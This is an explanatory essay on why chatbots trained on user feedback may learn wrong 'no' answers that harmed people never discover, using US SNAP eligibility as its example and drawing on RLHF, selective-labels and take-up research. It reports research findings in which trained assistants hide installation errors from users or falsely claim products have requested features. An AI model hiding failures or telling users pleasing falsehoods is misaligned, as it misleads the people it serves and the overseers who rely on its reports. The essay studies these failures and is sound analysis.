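# Training on user feedback when the people harmed by wrong answers never find out

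## How does user feedback train a chatbot?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on user feedback, which includes any signal users give about an answer, such as a thumbs up, a complaint, a follow-up message, or a return visit the next day. This works well for many mistakes, such as code that fails to run, because users notice them and react. It works badly when the person harmed by an answer never learns of the harm, as can happen with advice about public benefits. One clear case starts with a question people in the United States actually ask: "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" SNAP is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the US food benefit once called food stamps.

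The answer depends on the state. Federal law caps the savings a household may have, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026) gives the current cap as $3,000, or $4,750 if someone in the household is elderly or disabled. Most states have waived this cap. A state may treat a household as automatically eligible if it receives any benefit paid for by the federal welfare grant, even a brochure. In Delaware, a mention of a pregnancy prevention hotline on the application form is enough. The state can then set its own savings limit, or none. The June 2026 chart in the US Department of Agriculture's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026) lists 38 states and the District of Columbia as having no limit, although New York waives the limit only for households with earnings or dependent-care costs. Nebraska allows $25,000. In the other eleven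 states, $10,000 in countable savings is over the limit.

So a web page that gives the limit as $3,000 is accurate about federal law but misleading for most of the country. The rule may also change. *New SNAP rule could see 6.3 million people lose benefits* (Hooson, 2026) reported in November that the department wants to end the states' option. The proposal is open for comment, and the old rules still apply for now.

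Suppose a mother in Ohio has one small child, $10,000 in savings, no income since she lost her job, and nothing else that would disqualify her from food assistance. Ohio's SNAP program has no savings limit, so she could receive $562 a month, the maximum for two people. She asks a chatbot whether she qualifies, and it replies that SNAP has asset limits and that she probably does not. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave much the same answer in the tests behind Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, though newer models did far better. The chatbot's reply is short, polite and easy to follow, so she rates it as clear and helpful, and she never applies. No agency has a file on her, so no official tells her that she qualified. If she later runs short of money, she will blame the savings limit, which she still believes applies to her.

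Her case is a *wrong no*, in which the chatbot tells an entitled person that she is not entitled or that she doesn't need to do anything. It is also an *undiscovered error*, because she never learns of the harm.

Some terms from social policy help describe what she lost. An *entitlement* is a benefit that the law grants to everyone who meets its conditions, whether or not they know about it. It usually pays nothing until the person makes a *claim*, an application that an agency must decide. For SNAP the agency has 30 days, though Propel's *Benefits navigation and the potential of AI* points out that short-staffed offices sometimes take longer. Many rights also have a *deadline* for claiming, appealing a refusal or reporting a change such as a new job, and someone who is told there is nothing to do can lose money by missing it. *Non-take-up* means that eligible people do not receive a benefit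 they could claim.

One explanation for why eligible people don't take up benefits is *administrative burden*, a concept that Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) developed in *Administrative Burden* to describe how citizens experience the state. In *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, Herd and Moynihan (2025) divide it into learning costs (finding out that a programme exists and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and effort spent on forms and documents) and psychological costs (the emotional toll of dealing with officials). They hold that these costs can substantially limit eligible people's access. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she qualifies is trying to reduce the learning costs. If it wrongly tells her no, she also avoids the compliance and psychological costs, because she has no forms to fill in and no interview to dread. That may be part of why the wrong answer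 can feel like help.

### From a comparison to a score

The main method for training a model on human approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which teaches it to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and later researchers treat their procedure as standard.

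First, contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts in a training set, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them. For the SNAP question, answer A might be the confident "no" that the mother in Ohio received, and answer B might be "It depends on your state, and most states have no limit. Where do you live?" The contractor marks the one she prefers.

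Next, the engineers fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human approval. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for pairwise comparisons. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives for two answers to one prompt, it is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

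where *x* is the prompt and *r* is the score. In words: raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each answer's score, and A's share of the total is the probability that a person picks A. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means that people pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%.

To fit the reward model, engineers work backwards from the raters' choices to the scores that make those choices most probable. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger when the scores had made that result less likely. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the confident no to the answer with a question about the state, the no's score ends up higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41.

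This calculation does not include Ohio's rules, so the fact that Ohio has no savings limit can affect the score only if some rater knew it or looked it up, and based their choice on it. The 2017 work allowed for mistaken raters by assuming that people err at some constant rate, however obvious the better answer is. That assumption accounts for slips of attention, but it does not help when most raters share a false belief, because their ratings then agree just as they would if the belief were true.

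The last stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to keep the chatbot from producing gibberish that scores well. No human has seen most of the answers at this stage, so the reward model has to extrapolate from the comparisons it has. If raters liked crisp, definite replies to questions about tax or travel, a similar reply about SNAP may well score highly too.

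*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes variants that skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the preference data. This changes little for the mother in Ohio, since the chatbot is still trained on the same choices by the same people.

Developers also reward things other than user approval. OpenAI lists correctness and safety among its considerations, along with whether users like the answers, and it decides and revises how much each signal counts. A developer that checks answers about benefits against the actual rules can penalise one that wrongly tells someone they are ineligible, however many users liked it. But someone has to check the rules for fifty states and a great many programmes.

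### What the person giving the feedback can know

Ouyang and colleagues collected their comparisons from 40 paid contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. A paid rater sees the competing answers side by side and can, in principle, check the USDA chart before choosing. With enough time and a reason to be suspicious, she would catch the wrong "no". But she knows nothing about the user beyond the typed question, which does not mention Ohio, and she cannot find out what the user did afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

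Users know things that contractors do not. The mother in Ohio knows her state, her savings and whether the reply addressed what she meant. However, she asked because she did not know the rule, so when she rates the answer, she can judge its clarity, tone and relevance but has to trust that it states the rule correctly.

Explicit ratings like hers are also rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that people left heart reactions on roughly 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. The hearts clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, without any side-by-side comparisons. Each example was a stretch of conversation labeled 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart, and the model learned to predict the chance of a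 heart. Correct and harmful answers both get a 0 if nobody hearts them.

Users may rate a no poorly simply because it is unwelcome, so their ratings could discourage wrong noes even if nobody discovers the errors. Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users tend not to react positively when a chatbot declines a request. Declining a request is different from delivering bad news about eligibility, but suppose users react the same way to both. A mother in Texas with the same $10,000 faces a $5,000 limit, so the no is correct for her, but she is just as disappointed as the mother in Ohio. If both give a thumbs down, the reward model learns that noes are unpopular but not how to tell the false one from the true one. The easiest way for the chatbot to please both women is then to tell them both yes.

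Developers also infer feedback from users' behaviour. Han and colleagues mention whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the person returns the following day. These signals are plentiful because users don't have to press anything. They can even reflect what happened outside the chat, when a user comes back to complain that the advice failed. But the mother in Ohio has nothing to come back and complain about. Her silence could mean that she was satisfied, bored or interrupted, and even if developers interpreted it correctly, they would learn only whether she was content with the answer. Tracking return visits over weeks does not obviously help, because they measure loyalty to the chatbot, and Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

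The timing of ratings matters in another way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving conversational models already in public use, describes users who skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it when a concrete answer arrives. A model trained to predict thumbs therefore favours long replies over clarifying questions. Partly for this reason, the developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate answers. Users tend not to give a thumbs up to a message like "Which state do you live in?", even though it is the most useful reply a chatbot could give to the SNAP question from someone with $10,000 and no job.

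People give both paid comparisons and end-of-chat ratings before the consequences are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that RLHF relies mostly on such *immediate ratings* and explains what is wrong with them. The value of advice usually lies in what happens after the person acts on it, so someone who rates it on the spot is making a forecast, using beliefs that the advice has just shaped. The chatbot's answer has led the mother in Ohio to believe that she does not qualify. If that were true, the answer would have saved her an afternoon of paperwork and a humiliating refusal, so a thumbs up is a sensible rating given what she believes.

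### Credence goods

Economists call services like this *credence goods*, which are goods and services whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to the existing categories of search goods, which buyers can inspect before paying, and experience goods, whose quality buyers learn through use. Car repair is the usual example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, add medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city.

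They distinguish *overtreatment*, where the customer gets an expensive repair she did not need, from *undertreatment*, where she needed the expensive repair and got a cheap one. An overtreated customer drives away in a working car and cannot tell that a minor adjustment would have been enough. An undertreated customer finds that the car still does not run. The wrong no is closest to undertreatment, since the person forgoes something she needed, but nothing like the broken-down car shows her the mistake. The mother in Ohio still has trouble paying for food, but the explanation she was given for it does not involve the chatbot.

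The match is also imperfect because most of this literature concerns experts who profit from misleading their customers, and nobody profits when a chatbot talks someone out of a food benefit. The work on remedies still applies. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that if the customer pays only once the car is running, the garage has no reason to do less repair than the car needs. Warranties and legal liability have a similar effect, because they tie the expert's reward to how things turn out. A thumbs up at the end of a conversation rewards the chatbot before the outcome is known.

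## Which wrong answers do users never discover, and what does training do with them?

A chatbot can tell a user that she is eligible or that she isn't, and either answer can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. The mother in Ohio qualifies with her $10,000, and the mother in Texas does not. The table shows what happens when each of them believes the chatbot.

| The chatbot's answer | Ohio: she is entitled | Texas: she is not entitled |
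|---|---|---|
| "Yes, apply" | Correct. She claims and the agency pays. | Wrong yes. She claims and the agency refuses. |
| "No, you don't qualify" | Wrong no. She makes no claim. | Correct. She makes no claim. |

When the chatbot wrongly tells the mother in Texas that she qualifies, the agency's check can reveal the mistake. She sends in her bank statements and gets a letter saying that her savings are over the limit. But she may give up halfway through the form or blame the caseworker, or the agency may pay her by mistake and ask for the money back a year later. Even if she works out what happened, the developer hears about it only if she goes back to complain or stops using the chatbot.

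After a no, whether correct or wrong, neither woman files a claim or gets a letter, and the conversation probably ends politely. The mother in Ohio could discover the error only if a neighbour with similar savings happens to mention her own food benefit, or if she distrusts the chatbot and applies anyway.

Some harmful answers don't fit in the table because everything in them is true. A chatbot can answer the question correctly but leave out something the person needed to know, such as a deadline, a duty to report a change, or a second benefit she could also claim. Someone who misses an appeal deadline finds out when she appeals, and she is likely to blame herself or the agency's small print. Someone who doesn't report a new job may get a demand for repayment many months later, when she has forgotten the conversation. If the chatbot never mentions a second benefit, she may never hear of it,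 and the omission then has the same effect as a wrong no. Raters have trouble with omissions too, since they can notice that something is missing only if they already know it belongs in the answer.

### Feedback from one side only

Researchers in several fields have studied decisions where only one of the two options reveals whether the choice was right. In machine learning, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) describes a program that gets feedback only when it accepts something. Apples arrive one at a time, and the program either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was rotten. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filters as an example. People often don't check the messages that the filter has removed, so the filter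 gets feedback mainly on the ones it lets through.

For a chatbot that advises on benefits, telling a user to apply corresponds to tasting. How much the missing feedback matters depends on the rule the chatbot has to learn. If everyone qualifies except one small group, a chatbot that starts by telling everyone to apply makes one mistake, sees the refusal, and has found the exception. If only one small group qualifies, a chatbot that starts by telling everyone no is nearly always right, but it never finds the group. Raman and colleagues analyse this pair of rules. With full feedback, a learner needs at most one mistake for either rule. With one-sided feedback, the first rule still takes at most one mistake, but the expected number of mistakes for the second grows with the square root of the number of cases.

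The square root comes from a general result by Helmbold and his co-authors. Take a learner that, with full feedback, would make at most *M*₊ mistakes of accepting something bad and at most *M*₋ mistakes of rejecting something good. They showed how to convert it into a learner for one-sided feedback whose expected number of mistakes over *T* cases is at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that whenever the learner would discard an apple, it tastes it instead with a small probability *p*. Over *T* apples, it wastes at most about *pT* tastes on rotten ones. It discovers each of its *M*₋ wrong rejections after about 1/*p* repetitions, so it loses about *M*₋/*p* good apples. The sum of these two losses is smallest when *p* is the square root of *M*₋/*T*, where it equals the second term of the formula. With 10,000 apples and four wrong rejections to correct, the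 learner should taste 2% of the apples it would have discarded. It then wastes up to 200 tastes and loses up to 200 good apples, whereas with full feedback it would have made four mistakes.

A learner can recover from one-sided feedback if it keeps testing its own noes. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a way to do this without randomness, though with a slightly worse guarantee. But ordinary training on user feedback includes no such deliberate testing, and it may well reduce the little that happens anyway, because reinforcement learning makes low-scoring answers rarer. If "yes, apply" starts to score badly for some kind of case, the chatbot says it less often, fewer people claim, and there are fewer awards that could prove the noes wrong. Deliberate testing would also mean telling people to apply for benefits that the chatbot doesn't expect them to get, and whenever the no was right, someone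 would have filled in the forms for nothing. An expert who checks a few of the noes could provide the same information without anyone having to apply.

The same gap makes a model hard to evaluate as well as to train. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, with bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from people judges thought safe to release. Because these people are not a random sample, a model that looks accurate on them may do badly on the defendants judges detained.

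D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a graduate student helping a company automate small loans. If the program refused a loan that the loan officers had made, the company could check its decision against whether the borrower had repaid. If the program approved a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. D'Amour adds that a bad loan hurts the lender, who sees the loss, while a wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant, and no record shows the harm.

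A company that wants to replace a benefits chatbot would be in the same position. Say the current version told 400 of 1,000 people no, and the new version would tell 150 of those 400 yes. The old version's records can't show whether the new version fixed 150 errors or introduced 150. If the new version instead says no where the old one said yes, the company can find out whether it is too strict by checking whether those people got the benefit.

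A randomised trial solves part of this problem. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who showed that a trial of two live decision systems can reveal the difference in their error rates even though many outcomes stay hidden. The same reasoning applies to benefits. Suppose a lottery assigns users to two chatbots, and everyone who is told they are entitled applies. If 300 out of 1,000 users of the first chatbot receive an award and only 260 out of 1,000 users of the second do, then the second left about 40 more entitled people without a claim, because the lottery gave both groups about the same number of entitled people. The trial can't identify those 40 people, and it needs records of awards, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't provide.

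Without such a correction, retraining can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, all of whom have good outcomes. Each round of training on this data pushes the model's single parameter towards the end of its permitted range, because the model rejects the people whose outcomes would have pushed the parameter back.

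Medical researchers have known about the problem for longer. In 1983 Begg and Greenes analysed what they called *verification bias*, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients whose first test was positive. The test then seems better at detecting the disease than it is, because most of the cases it missed are never found. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* mentions a study of lung scans in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results went on to the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias as closely related to selective labels.

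*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which a clinic scans 500 people for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Going by the biopsies alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the patients who had biopsies were typical of others with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans had cancer, and so did 50 of the 400 with normal scans. In that case, the scan caught only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

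The distortion could be larger for a chatbot, because almost nobody checks when it tells them they aren't entitled. If it tells 800 of 1,000 entitled people to apply and the other 200 not to, and 2% of those 200 find out it was wrong, the visible record consists of 800 awards and 4 complaints. From that record, the chatbot seems to have recognised 99.5% of the entitled people, when it recognised 80%.

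### Raters who see part of what happened

In the bail, loan and cancer examples, a careful analyst can at least see that the outcome is missing. In chatbot training, the data often contains a thumbs up instead, from a user who never discovered that the answer was wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does when people rate behaviour they have only partly seen.

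Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. The assistant can install normally, so that a failure produces an error message, or it can suppress the errors. A log with no errors might mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never attempted that step. If users aren't suspicious enough of such a log, they rate it above one that shows an error, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In small simulations, the assistant switched between hiding errors and installing normally at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

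The general argument compares two quantities. Call *J* the true average value of what the assistant does, and *J*_obs the average value as it appears to a rater who sees only the observations and fills in the rest from her beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF maximises *J*_obs. The difference between the two is

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

where *E*⁺ is how much the rater overestimates on average and *E*⁻ is how much she underestimates. Suppose that training settles on a way of behaving that looks better than the truly best one and is in fact worse. Then *J*_obs has gone up and *J* has gone down, so the left side has grown. The right side can grow only if overestimation has increased, underestimation has decreased, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*,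 because the assistant has given up real value to make a better impression. The theorem says that at least one of them must occur. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that raters tend to choose whichever option looks better given their beliefs. Nothing in it requires the assistant to intend to deceive.

The wrong no fits this scheme well. Suppose it costs the mother in Ohio $3,000 in missed benefits, while a correct no costs nothing. She can't tell which one she has been given. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the chatbot is mistaken, either no looks to her like an expected loss of $30. That understates the loss from a wrong no by $2,970 and overstates the loss from a correct one by $30. A wrong yes that leads to $50 of wasted effort is visible, because the user gets a refusal letter. People who rate what they can see will therefore rate the $50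 error as worse than the $3,000 one. A chatbot could also overjustify its correct noes, for example by quoting pages of regulations to remove the last 1% of doubt, which would waste the reader's time.

The gap would close if raters knew exactly how the chatbot behaves and what its answers lead to. If they knew that one in five of its "no" answers was wrong, they could lower their rating of every "no" by $600, and the ratings would be right on average even if no one discovered any individual error. Lang and colleagues treat such knowledge as unrealistic, and it certainly is for a user who asked because she didn't know the rule.

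Lang and colleagues also asked whether engineers could repair the training by modelling what raters see and believe. This sometimes helps. In three out of four toy settings, a version of RLHF that accounted for the raters' limited view found the best behaviour where the ordinary version had not. But they also proved that some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the rater. When two outcomes look identical to her, her choices reveal only the average of their values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For the mother with her 1% doubt, the average is −$30. Values of $0 for a correct no and −$3,000 for a wrong one produce that average, but so do −$30 for both, or −$40 for a correct no and +$960 for a wrong one, which would reward the chatbot for its mistakes. Unless the engineers have other evidence that separates the two outcomes, they can't learn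 which values are right from more ratings of the same kind. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing in some expensive judgements by people who can see everything.

### Counting the errors that people discover

A made-up example shows how poorly the number of discovered errors can reflect the harm. Suppose people discover a wrong yes 90% of the time and a wrong no 2% of the time. A wasted claim costs $50 in time and trouble, and a missed benefit costs $3,000, a little over five months of the $562 a month that the mother in Ohio could have received. A developer tests two versions of a chatbot on the same number of people.

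| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong yes errors | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong no errors | 20 | 200 |
| Errors that people discover | 90.4 | 13 |
| Total harm | $65,000 | $600,500 |

Users discover 90 of Model A's wrong yeses and, on average, 0.4 of its wrong noes. They discover 9 of Model B's wrong yeses and 4 of its wrong noes. A developer who chooses the model with fewer complaints will choose B, which draws about one-seventh as many complaints as A but does about nine times as much harm. B also makes more errors in total, 210 against A's 120, so even a simple count of all errors, discovered or not, would have favoured A.

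The choice of B doesn't depend on the exact discovery rates. B has 90 fewer wrong yeses than A and 180 more wrong noes, so it draws fewer complaints whenever people discover a wrong yes more than twice as often as a wrong no. If they discover 90% of wrong yeses, they would have to discover more than 45% of wrong noes for A to draw fewer complaints. A does less harm than B unless a wasted claim is more than twice as harmful as a missed benefit.

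The same numbers tell us what a chatbot should say when it is unsure. Let *p* be the probability that the person is entitled. If the chatbot says "apply", there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it has wasted $50. If it says "don't apply", there is a probability of *p* that it has cost her $3,000. "Apply" is the better answer when

$$50(1-p) < 3000p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{50}{3050} \approx 1.6\%$$

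Now suppose that training counts each discovered error as one bad mark, whatever it cost. "Apply" earns 0.9 bad marks when it is wrong, on average, and "don't apply" earns 0.02. "Apply" then scores better only when

$$0.9(1-p) < 0.02p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{0.9}{0.92} \approx 97.8\%$$

For anyone whose chance of being entitled lies between 1.6% and 97.8%, training on discovered errors favours the more harmful answer. If nine in ten people in a group qualify, telling them all to apply produces 9 discovered errors per hundred people, while telling them all not to apply produces 1.8. A chatbot trained on those errors would therefore advise them all not to apply.

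The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two discovery rates:

| People discover a wrong yes | People discover a wrong no | "Apply" scores better above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 2% | 96.2% |
| 90% | 20% | 81.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

Even in the last row, where people discover both kinds of error equally often, the threshold is far from 1.6%, because the marking has two faults. Some errors stay hidden, and a lost afternoon counts as much as a lost $3,000. If the developer fixed only the second fault, by weighting each discovered error by its cost, the average penalty would be $45 for a wrong yes and $60 for a wrong no, which gives a threshold of about 43%. The developer has to fix both faults to get down to 1.6%.

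These calculations assume that people do what the chatbot tells them, the agency decides every claim correctly, complaints reach the developer, and correct answers all score the same. They also assume that the costs are the same for everyone, which is clearly false. Someone who loses a day's wages to a wasted claim pays far more than $50. Even if a wasted claim cost $500, though, the true threshold would be only about 14%.

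A more serious objection is that a threshold of 1.6% is absurd as a policy. At a 2% chance of entitlement, 49 of every 50 claims would fail, and the agency would have to process them all while other applicants waited. The $50 doesn't include what those applicants lose. The two-answer setup is also artificial, because a chatbot that gives the mother a 2% chance could ask which state she lives in. Both points raise the sensible threshold for a flat "apply", but it is hard to see how they could raise it to anywhere near 97.8%.

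### Good news pulls the other way

In the examples so far, users gave feedback after the agency's decision. When users rate answers immediately, the mother in Texas has not yet been refused, and a wrong "yes" still sounds like good news.

Liang and colleagues call what she expects to gain at that moment the *foresight value* of the answer. The *hindsight value* is her expected gain based on a separate estimate of the world that the chatbot's answer has not influenced. The chatbot can raise the foresight value, and the immediate rating with it, by making her too hopeful. In their simulated shopping conversations, training on immediate ratings led the chatbot to claim falsely that products had the features a customer wanted, and satisfaction rose while real usefulness fell.

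If users rated answers at the end of the conversation only by whether they heard what they hoped to hear, "yes" would be rated higher than "no" at any probability of entitlement. The threshold for "apply" on this benefits question would then be zero, compared with 1.6% based on the true cost and 97.8% based on a count of errors discovered later.

Training on both kinds of feedback gives a result somewhere in between. Suppose the pleasure of hearing a yes raises the score by half as much as a discovered error lowers it. "Apply" then scores higher when *p* is above (0.9 − 0.5)/0.92, or about 43%. If the pleasure counts for 0.9 of an error or more, "apply" always scores higher. Nobody can predict from theory alone whether a company's chatbot will lean towards wrong yeses or wrong noes without knowing when the company collects its feedback and how much each kind counts. The strength of raters'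 preference for good news in this setting is also uncertain. Some may prefer a crisp no to a vague yes, particularly paid raters whose own money isn't at stake.

With the costs in this example, leaning towards yes does much less damage. Among 1,000 people, 300 of them entitled, a chatbot that tells everyone to apply wastes $35,000 worth of their time, while one that tells everyone not to bother loses them $900,000. But on subjects where a mistaken claim leads to a large repayment demand or a penalty, leaning towards yes could be more dangerous.

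An answer can also please a user by telling her she doesn't need to do something, such as report a new job, or by leaving out the duty to report it. She likes the answer at the end of the conversation, and if it later costs her money, she may not connect the loss with the chatbot. Wrong reassurance and omitted warnings may therefore be the errors that user feedback is least able to correct, whether the developer collects it right after the conversation or later.

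### What silence counts as

Most users never press a feedback button, so a developer has to decide how to interpret their silence. The developer can count it as approval, on the theory that people complain when something is wrong, or treat it as missing data and learn nothing from it.

Suppose 1,000 people are told no, 200 of them wrongly. Four of the 200 find out and complain, and 5% of the other 996 press thumbs up. That is about 50 people, about 10 of whom got a wrong answer. If the developer counts silence as approval, the approval rate is 99.6%, and training receives 196 wrong answers marked as good and only 4 marked as bad. If the developer treats silence as missing data, the approval rate is 50 out of 54, or about 93%, and only about 10 wrong answers are marked as good. This greatly improves training by removing most of the false lessons, but the approval rate still overstates the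 true accuracy, which is 80%.

The estimate stays too high because the silence isn't random. Most people who were wrongly told no stay silent because they don't know about the error. A developer who knew that people discover 2% of wrong noes could divide the 4 complaints by 2% to get the 200 errors. But a developer who believed the rate was 10% would estimate only 40. The complaints alone can't show which rate is right.

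Even when users discover every error, ratings are hard to interpret because many users never give one. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) considers a system that gets 5 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down for every 100 answers. Those counts would fit a system where 30% of answers are good and 17% of satisfied users give a thumbs up. They would also fit one where 70% are good, only 7% of satisfied users give a thumbs up, and dissatisfied users are nearly five times as likely to react. The paper's method narrows the range by using outside knowledge of how often people respond. However, its equations count every thumbs up as a good answer, which is a mistake when a user gives a thumbs up to a wrong "no".

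Response rates also differ between topics. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) looks at signals such as whether a user copies an answer. People who ask factual questions often copy the answers they like, while people who are just chatting rarely copy anything, even when they are pleased. A correction that assumes one response rate for all conversations will therefore be wrong for some of them. For benefits questions, the correction would need separate rates for correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and the developer can't estimate those rates without finding out which answers were correct.

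Some developers try to choose more carefully which reactions to learn from. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built several versions of a program that reads a customer's reaction and decides whether a small model should learn from the conversation. One version followed a written guide that counted moving on without comment as mild approval. Under the next version's guide, the model was to learn nothing from that, or from polite thanks for trying. The stricter version made far fewer mistakes in a simulated shop, where customers knew whether they had got the right product. Kongsilp then tried the stricter version on simulated customer service, where customers couldn't see the company's database and so couldn't tell whether the agent had done what they asked. The program generally read their reactions correctly, and their thanks were sincere, but 80% of the conversations it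 accepted as good examples were failures.

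## How many people miss benefits they could claim, and why?

The calculations so far assumed that people discover only 2% of wrong noes. Nobody has measured that rate for chatbots, but researchers have spent decades estimating how many people go without a benefit they could claim. Their estimates matter here because a wrong no is easier to spot where nearly everyone who qualifies gets the money than where half of them go without.

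### Counting people who never applied

No agency has a list of people who never applied, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. They start with a survey that records each household's income, savings and family members. A computer model of the benefit rules then works out which of these households qualify, and the researchers compare that number with the number who receive the benefit:

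$$\text{take-up rate} = \frac{\text{households that receive the benefit}}{\text{households that qualify}} \times 100$$

If 1,000 households in the survey qualify and 600 receive the benefit, take-up is 60% and non-take-up is 40%.

In *Unclaimed Support*, Popova, Vella and colleagues (2026) estimated benefit take-up in the UK from 2008 to 2023, using a large annual household survey and a public model of the tax and benefit system. Child Benefit goes to people raising children, and since 2013 a tax charge has taken it back from better-off families. Its take-up fell from about 90% to about 80%. The government merged six older benefits into Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, partly to raise take-up. Combined take-up of Universal Credit and those older benefits was 65–70% until 2015, then declined to about 60%. Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of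 poorer pensioners, had the lowest take-up throughout, between 40% and 50%.

Take-up estimates can be wrong about both how many people receive a benefit and how many are eligible. A pensioner who receives Pension Credit but forgets to mention it looks like someone who missed out, so the take-up estimate is too low. The same happens if she hides some savings and the model counts her as eligible when she isn't. If she reports a benefit she doesn't get, the estimate is too high. Since 2019/20, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the survey, has used its own records to correct many of the forgotten payments. But this doesn't correct for people who never took part, and the survey still contains about 30% fewer Universal Credit recipients and 27% fewer Pension Credit recipients than the official caseload.

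The missing recipients lower the estimated rate less than in proportion to their number, because the survey leaves them out of both the claimants and the entitled population. Suppose that 65 of every 100 entitled pensioners claim. If the survey misses 27% of the claimants and none of the non-claimants, it finds about 47 claimants among 82 entitled people, a rate of 58%. This explains part of the gap between Popova and colleagues' estimate of 40–50% and the official rate at the time, about 65%. Unreported savings may explain some of the rest. Popova and colleagues treat their estimated rates as a likely lower bound and put more trust in the trends.

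As a check, they counted the people who reported a benefit even though the model found them ineligible. For Pension Credit, this group was only 3–5% of the size of the eligible group, which they took as a sign that the estimates are reliable. I̶t̶ 

catches people whom the model wrongly rules out. It can't catch a pensioner with hidden savings whom the model wrongly rules in, and cases like hers are the ones that make non-take-up look too high.

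People who miss out tend to be better off than others who qualify. In 2023, take-up of Universal Credit and its predecessors was 24 percentage points lower in the top income quarter of eligible people than in the bottom quarter, and for Pension Credit the gap was 28 points. Working-age non-claimants were typically due less than half as much as claimants, and about half had a job, compared with a third of claimants.

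People with little to gain may not bother to claim, in which case much of the non-take-up is a reasonable choice. But people with a job and some savings are also more likely to assume that benefits are for others, which would explain the income pattern just as well. Popova and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. They did find that changes in who was eligible should have raised working-age take-up by three to seven points since 2008, but it fell by about five. That suggests the fall came from changes in the rules, or in how people respond to them.

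### The unclaimed money

Ghelani, Godoy and Hession (2025), in *Missing Out 2025*, estimated that £24.1 billion in benefits and social tariffs would go unclaimed in Great Britain in 2025/26. Social tariffs are discounts on broadband, water and energy for poorer customers. They wrote the report for Policy in Practice, which sells benefits calculators and data tools and so has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Universal Credit makes up £11.1 billion of the total, council tax support £3.3 billion and carer's allowance £2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Unclaimed benefits reach new high with households missing out on £24 billion*. The company thinks seven million households are missing out, by an average of about £3,400 each.

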